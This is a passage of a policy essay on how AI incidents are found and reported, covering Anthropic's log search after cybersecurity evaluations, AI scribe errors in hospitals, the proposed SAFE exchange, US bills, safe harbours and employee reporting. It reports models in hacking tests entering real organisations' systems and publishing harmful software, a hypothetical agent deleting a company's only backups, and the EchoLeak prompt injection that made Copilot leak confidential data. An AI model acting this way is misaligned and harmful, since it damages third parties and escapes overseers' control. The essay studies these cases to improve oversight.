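KQED reports that California's law did not require OpenAI to report the incident because it caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The first reason is sound for the three categories of incident that require harm, but the second is less certain. In the wording that Sidhu and colleagues quote, the exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only if the evaluation was designed to elicit deception. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking. The exclusion alone may therefore not settle whether OpenAI had to report the incident, though its lawyers could still argue that the models had not deceived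 the company or had not materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began its search on 23 July with the logs of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents in which a model entered the systems of a real organisation. The earliest dated from April, so evidence of it had been in the logs for about three months.

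Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had noticed the three incidents. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and reached two of them, which hadn't noticed either. In one incident, a model had published harmful software in a public registry. The registry's security systems removed it automatically, but this didn't alert Anthropic. As far as anyone knows, the incidents' capture rate was zero until Anthropic looked for them.

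The AI Incident Database dates the registry incident to 30 July, the day Anthropic published its account, although Anthropic had found all three incidents by 24 July. A timeline based on the database's dates would therefore place this incident too late.

KQED notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that have publicly disclosed such failures, and that other companies' silence doesn't mean they had none. Ranking companies by disclosed incidents would penalise these two for disclosing them, just as ranking hospital wards by incident reports can penalise the safer ward. Anthropic had a reputation to protect and describes its incidents as mainly operational failures. But publishing nothing would have been easier, since the organisations it reached had not noticed the incidents.

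In November 2026, the newest entry on the AI Incident Database's home page also involved a safety test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had published a report that agents run by another firm, Trajectory Labs, had tried to exploit its website. The incident is in the database only because Epoch AI chose to write about it.

### Searching the logs

Anthropic's search was similar to a hospital record review. It didn't depend on anyone reporting the incidents, and it used a trigger, the possibility of internet access, to narrow down which runs to examine. Like hospital reviewers, Anthropic found harm that its normal monitoring had missed. But it was searching its own records, while the inspector general's reviewers were independent of the hospitals. Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and that METR would have access to all the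 transcripts.

Complete logs record every step a model took, so investigators can search them again when they learn about a new kind of failure. Anthropic found all three incidents in the two days after it started its review, presumably using software to read most of the logs.

Logs also provide the denominator that news databases lack. The three incidents involved six runs, so the rate was:

6 / 141,006 = about 1 run in 23,500

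This figure doesn't apply to ordinary use of Claude. The models were running without their usual safeguards, had been told to break into a computer, and wrongly believed they had no internet access. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so the six failures were not independent.

The review may have missed incidents too. If METR searched the same logs without seeing Anthropic's results, the overlap between the two lists would roughly indicate how many incidents both had missed, though with only three known incidents the estimate would be very uncertain. Anthropic could learn more by planting copies of known incidents in the logs, with changed details, and counting how many the search finds. Even if it found all 40 of 40, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 93%. Anthropic would also learn little about how well the search finds kinds of incident that nobody had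 thought to plant.

Complete logs can go unread. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner, and that both it and Irregular could have reviewed them more thoroughly. Automatic monitors also miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Some harm also happens where the developer can't see it. Its logs may show that a chatbot gave bad medical advice, but not whether the user followed it and became ill. The developer, the business that put the chatbot on a website and the user's doctor each have part of the evidence. Combining their records would reveal more incidents, but would also expose private conversations to more people.

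### AI errors inside hospitals

Hospitals already have reporting systems, but to report an error made by clinical AI, a doctor or nurse must notice that something is wrong, realise that AI was involved, and fill in the form.

Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) reports remarks by Raj Ratwani, who directs a research centre on human error at MedStar Health, a US hospital group. He said his organisation had evaluated AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes, and found several errors in each consultation, such as leaving out critical information or adding something that didn't belong. Ratwani also cited simulations in which 75% of doctors missed an error when reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients' messages.

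Staff may notice an error without realizing that an AI made it. Suppose an AI scribe mishears the weight of the 20 kg child who needs morphine and writes 44 kg in the draft, and the doctor signs it. A nurse later sees that the child can't weigh 44 kg and files a report. She can't tell that software wrote the number, so she selects "wrong weight in record". Her colleagues may then remind doctors to check weights while the scribe keeps making the same mistake with other patients.

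MedStar has added a way to indicate possible AI involvement to its reporting system. Ratwani calls this "a weak solution" because staff may blame something else. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose AI-drafted notes contain 1,000 serious errors, and doctors and nurses notice 25% of them, the share of doctors who caught the error in the simulations. If they report 6% of those, as staff did with the prescribing errors they noticed at two Australian hospitals, and recognise the AI's role in half of the reports, then:

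1,000 × 25% × 6% × 50% = 7.5

The hospital would have seven or eight reports that mention AI. This estimate uses inputs from different settings, and the last input is a guess, but the true number of reports would have to be many times higher to give a fair picture of the scribe.

Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, manages more than 100 algorithms. It is adding an AI flag to its reporting system and has opened an inbox for problems that don't affect safety. Clinicians who understand AI help review the reports. Nicoleta Economou, who leads this work, said that many hospitals have no consistent way to link a safety event to a particular AI system, and that patients and staff may not know when AI is influencing care. Expert reviewers can correct some reports that staff misclassified, but they can't examine errors that nobody reported.

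Medical device incidents can also take years to appear in public databases. In mid-2026 the AI Incident Database added a case from May 2023, in which an AI-enabled navigation system allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke during sinus surgery. The entry does not establish that the software was at fault.

MedStar is therefore working towards regular tests of its AI tools, like those American hospitals already use for prescribing software. A hospital could also label AI-written text in the record, so the nurse who doubts the child's weight can see where it came from. If patients agree, the hospital could keep recordings, and a reviewer could compare a random sample of them with the scribe's drafts to find its error rate, and with the notes doctors signed to find how many of those errors they had corrected. This would work whether or not anyone filed a report.

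## Who should receive AI incident reports, and on what terms

A nurse who reports a mistake risks discipline, while an AI company risks lawsuits, trouble with regulators and lost sales, and its lawyers can weigh those risks before anyone outside hears about the incident. Protections written for nurses therefore don't transfer easily to AI companies. For example, removing a company's name from a report does little to conceal its identity when only a handful of developers make models that could have done what the report describes.

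### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database expecting companies and governments to collect and share incidents too. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he writes that eight years later this has largely not happened, and blames much of this on liability. People who sue over a faulty product have to prove that it harmed them. Before the trial, they can use a process called discovery to demand any frank account the company has written of what its AI system did and why. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta and Google to pay damages in a case about social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome. Companies collect complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in their models, but they avoid describing them as harm.

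McGregor is drawing on his own experience, not a survey of companies. But *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites studies from other fields in which companies and individuals often gave legal uncertainty and fear of liability as reasons for not reporting.

McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements. If an agent deletes a customer's records, the lawyers might give the engineers a rule that the agent must confirm a backup exists before deleting anything, without giving them a document that describes the customer's loss. This could make that company's agent safer, but other companies would learn nothing from it.

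He advises governments to begin with security incidents, because they have shared information about software vulnerabilities for decades and companies generally accept that sharing it helps them too. Collecting evidence of harm that could increase powerful companies' liabilities would be much harder politically. His advice is realistic, but it would leave out many of the errors that matter most to patients and users, such as an AI scribe recording the wrong weight for a child. Security reporting practices may not suit those errors either, because publishing a security hole can help attackers, whereas every hospital using the scribe should hear about the wrong weight as soon as possible.

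### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The most detailed plan for security incidents comes from industry. The Open Secure AI Alliance formed on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. On 4 August it proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among the contributors to the draft.

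According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, the draft invites AI developers, businesses that use models, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. Members would report an incident if an AI system:

- accessed or exploited somebody else's system without permission;
- breached confidential information;
- kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission.

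They would also report certain near misses, and preserve the prompts, the record of the agent's actions, and the permissions and credentials it had. The draft sets these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers whose data may credibly have leaked |
| 4 business days | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
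| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Provides an update on its fixes |

Cybersecurity Dive reports the 72-hour deadline and adds that security, legal and investigative constraints can limit what a member publishes at 30 days. SAFE would look for failures that recur across members and recommend ways to prevent them. Government agencies could attend only as "non-controlling observers".

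Under the draft, a company would have to report an incident even if its model believed it was in a simulation, so the three incidents from Anthropic's hacking tests would have qualified. Anthropic had found all three by Friday 24 July. If the deadline runs from discovery, its confidential report would have been due on Thursday 30 July, about when it published its account. But the earliest incident dated from April, and a reporting deadline can't help until someone discovers the incident.

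SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance. An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there was "very little pushback", but the companies most likely to object were not members. The alliance's own page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, lists SAFE as a request for comments, so it is still a proposal.

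### Whether the recipient has to be neutral

SAFE's drafters cite the aviation scheme in which pilots report to NASA. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official who once reported his own airspace violation to NASA, objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. He argues in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that pilots trust NASA because it is a public body with no power to punish them and no commercial interest in the outcome. SAFE's member companies would help decide what counts as an incident and which lessons to publish.

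Accascina wants bodies such as the OECD to help design SAFE's categories and distribute its lessons from the start, because the categories would be difficult to change later. He doesn't want governments to run SAFE. He proposes a default of "reports confidential, lessons public", with narrow, temporary exceptions that someone other than the company involved can review.

The Linux Foundation says SAFE should operate neutrally, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls its findings. That would stop Nvidia from suppressing a report about itself. It would do less to protect the findings from interests that most members share, such as keeping an embarrassing weakness out of the news. Accascina's rule on publication addresses that problem more directly.

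A neutral recipient isn't enough to make companies take part. NASA also runs a confidential scheme for American railways, which Wei and Heim describe as a failure because only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some of those later left because they thought it didn't work. SAFE has already attracted far more organisations than the railway scheme, but it could have the same problem if the largest AI developers stay out.

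### One report for every company affected

Outside researchers find many flaws in AI systems, but they face different obstacles to reporting them than companies do. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that researchers often lack legal protection and a good way to distribute what they find. Many therefore report nothing, or tell only one developer when several developers' systems have the same flaw.

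FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, is a free online tool meant to help people get reports of AI flaws to the right organisations. Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text in an invoice can make an AI agent pay the wrong account, and that the trick works on models from three companies. She classifies the problem, answers six required questions and can fill in up to 30 fields if she has more detail. The tool then suggests developers, security agencies and incident databases that should receive the report, and she chooses among them. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more.

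FLARE-AI is still a demonstration. At its release it could deliver reports to only a few organisations, and reporters had to download the finished report and send it to any others themselves. Even delivering every report automatically wouldn't ensure that anyone fixed the flaws. Hospitals have also made reports easier to file, and then struggled to act on them.

A bill in the US House of Representatives, H.R. 9333, would create a public system for collecting such reports. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, to set up a voluntary national database of AI flaws. A flaw would count whether or not it had done harm, so the researcher's invoice trick would qualify even if no one had lost money.

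The bill is more cautious about incidents. NIST would gather companies, researchers and others to consider whether voluntary incident tracking would be useful and worth the cost, and would report to Congress within three years. The bill doesn't protect those who report incidents from liability. The committee passed it, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of that summer's AI bills had reached the House floor. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

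### Voluntary or mandatory, confidential or public

Another House bill, H.R. 9477, would make reporting mandatory. According to *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a summary by the policy-tracking service PRIA, developers of the most capable models would have seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about events such as the theft of a model's weights or a model's attempt to deceive its evaluators.

Wei and Heim compare reporting schemes on seven dimensions, which they developed from nine American industries. The table applies these dimensions to SAFE and the two bills.

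| Dimension | SAFE | H.R. 9333 | H.R. 9477 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Learning | Mainly enforcement and quick response |
| Who reports to whom | Members report to an exchange built around them | Companies, researchers and others report to NIST or a research institution it chooses | Developers report to the Secretary of Commerce |
| Type of incident | Security | Safety and security | Safety and security |
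| How far the risk has developed | Harm events and some near misses | Flaws, with or without harm | Dangerous behaviour and capabilities, with or without harm |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary | Mandatory, with fines of up to $2 million a day |
| Who learns the reporter's identity | SAFE, and sometimes the public | NIST would decide | The government, but not the public |
| What happens next | Analysis, recommendations and some publication | A national database | Investigation, subpoenas and warnings to Congress |

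Wei and Heim found that schemes rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals require opposite choices. A company will be more candid about a near miss if the recipient can't fine it. But if an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, a regulator needs to know, even if the company doesn't want to report it. Separate schemes can handle these two cases better than a single compromise scheme.

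Mandates can produce reports that companies would otherwise withhold. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in one US database of medical device problems came from manufacturers that had to file them. They also cite a study in which complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% after states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Complaints are only a rough measure of theft, but the study suggests that a reporting duty can change what companies do, perhaps by making them more careful to prevent incidents they would have to report.

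Companies also look for gaps in the rules. Some states didn't require notification if the stolen data was encrypted, and companies used this exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. An AI law that covers only incidents outside testing would invite similar arguments about what counts as a test. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends covering near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use.

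The case for keeping voluntary schemes separate can also serve the industry's interests. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes a channel that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, use to share information about threats and weaknesses. The slides warn against designing such channels in a way that accidentally triggers a duty to report. Avoiding that duty protects candid discussion, but unless a mandate covers the same events, competitors could all know about a serious incident while the government did not.

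Having several reporting schemes also creates paperwork. Wei and Heim count at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements across 22 US federal agencies, some of them duplicates. A common form like FLARE-AI's could reduce this burden, as long as a confidential report to one body didn't automatically reach a regulator.

### Whether reporting should protect a company

Suppose an agent has damaged a customer's data, and the customer doesn't know what caused it. The company expects to pay $50 million if the truth comes out, and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that this will happen without a report. Silence then costs it $5 million on average, and telling the customer costs $50 million. If the company could be fined only when a hidden incident came to light, the fine would have to exceed $450 million to make silence the more expensive choice:

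10% × ($50 million + $450 million) = $50 million

At H.R. 9477's maximum of $2 million a day, the fine would take 225 days to reach that level. The calculation probably overstates the temptation to hide an incident, because companies also care about their reputations and employees may refuse to hide it. Still, a modest fine may not be enough when outsiders are unlikely to discover an incident.

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a safe harbour to protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from discovery. The survey is weak evidence because it covers physicians rather than companies and records only what they say they would do, but the result is consistent with McGregor's account. Fear of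 lawsuits can also lead companies to keep fewer records, which leaves less to learn from.

The main objection is that immunity could leave injured people without compensation. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) treats liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for rules on frontier AI. A company that knew reporting an incident would remove its liability might also spend less on prevention. And companies have disclosed some incidents without being given immunity. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI published six more in September 2026, along with a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models. Supporters of a safe harbour can reply that OpenAI chose what to publish, and that most developers have published much less.

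In a comment on Accascina's article, a reader, Justin Philip Flores, argued that lawmakers would find it hard to offer AI companies the kind of protection that pilots get. He added that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray off course without a report, but the public learned of recent AI incidents only when companies chose to disclose them. Accascina agreed this was a good point and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record.

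The pilots' waiver removes only the regulator's penalty, so passengers can still claim compensation. A comparable rule for AI would waive the fine if a company promptly reported an unintended near miss, and leave victims free to sue over incidents that caused harm.

Lawmakers can also keep a report out of court while leaving the facts in it available as evidence. H.R. 9477 would bar anyone from using, in a case against a developer, material that the developer created only to prepare its report. The logs would still be available, much as American hospitals can keep some safety reports out of court but not the patient's chart. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* objects that SAFE would require companies to preserve logs that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand. That is a deterrent to joining, but shielding the logs would deprive an injured customer of the best evidence of what happened.

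The case for a safe harbour is strongest for near misses, because there is no victim whose claim it would block. Companies still have reason to fear reporting them. If an agent nearly deletes one customer's records in March and deletes another's in June, the March report could prove that the company knew of the danger. The safe harbour could end if the company failed to fix the problem within a set time, so that reporting didn't become an excuse for doing nothing. Nobody has tested such an arrangement on AI developers, and GovAI sensibly recommends a pilot.

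### Employees who report

A safe harbour for the company does not protect an engineer whose manager would rather not file a report. Her position is much closer to the nurse's, because her employer can dismiss her.

California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier developers. The developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a problem if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law's safety rules or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, though anonymity may offer little protection if only three people knew about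 the problem, as on a small hospital ward.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard such cases are to judge. In October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, from the Associated Press, reported both accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", said its investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and denied dismissing the researchers for raising safety concerns. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. He also said that talking to METR was part of his job.

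Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the researchers shared, what OpenAI's policies allowed and how the company had treated similar cases. OpenAI had an interest in the result because it investigated its own employees, and the researchers had an interest in having their account believed. A panel from outside the company could decide such cases more credibly, for the same reason that a hospital shouldn't let a manager judge an error that the manager helped to cause.

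SB 53 may not protect conversations like these, because the recipients it lists don't include outside evaluators such as METR. Other employment laws might still apply. Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list and set rules on what employees may share with them, so that staff would know beforehand which conversations were protected.

The three researchers also wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. That is plausible, but fear is easier to document than a fall in reporting, as was also true of nurses after RaDonda Vaught's conviction.

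### Who investigates, and with what records

The company involved usually knows most about an incident and can investigate fastest, but it has reasons to prefer some explanations to others. An outside evaluator is more independent, though it may see only what the company lets it see. GovAI notes that OpenAI told the EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, but that EU rules don't require an independent outside investigation. GovAI recommends requiring one for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

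CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes an independent agency to investigate AI incidents. A possible model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents but doesn't regulate the companies involved. Wei and Heim write that the board lets outside experts and other parties take part, and that companies cooperate partly to get information about the accident. An AI agency would also need the power to demand records, since a company that feared its findings could otherwise refuse to help.

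*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out which records investigators need. It looks for causes in how developers built the system, the situation where someone used it, and the agent's own errors of observation, understanding, decision or action. An investigation of the agent that deleted an "old-backups" folder containing the only copy of a company's customer records would consider all three.

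| What the investigator asks | Record that could help answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the engineer ask for? | Her exact instructions and the developer's standing instructions |
| What did the agent know about the folder? | The files it opened and the results of its searches |
| Why did it choose this folder? | Its written reasoning, with caution, because that may not reflect the real cause |
| Had an update changed its behaviour? | The model version and a log of changes to the model and surrounding software |
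| Why could it delete the folder? | Its permissions and the state of the server before and after |

An investigator should also see the approval prompt and how long the engineer looked at it. Without that record, the company might blame her for approving a deletion when nothing in the prompt showed that there was no other copy.

Ezell and colleagues suggest that an incident report should identify the model and tools and include a redacted activity log, while the company keeps the full logs for investigators. This limits how many people see private conversations, but the company has to keep the logs long enough for investigators to use them. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues found that Anthropic normally stored what users and its models wrote for 30 days, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store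 nothing. If Anthropic had kept its test logs for only 30 days, it would have deleted the evidence of the April break-in long before its July search.

Public accounts often leave out these details. In the EchoLeak case, researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from the published information whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and obeyed anyway. The two failures might need different remedies, and outsiders can't judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate without knowing which one occurred.

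If the developer has kept the exact model, settings and software, an investigator can run the same task again from the same starting point, which is impossible with a nurse. If the agent deletes the folder in 95 of 100 runs on a copy of the server, the company can reproduce the fault and use it to test a fix. If the agent deletes the folder in only one run, testing a fix would take many more runs, and the company would do better to remove the agent's permission to delete backups.
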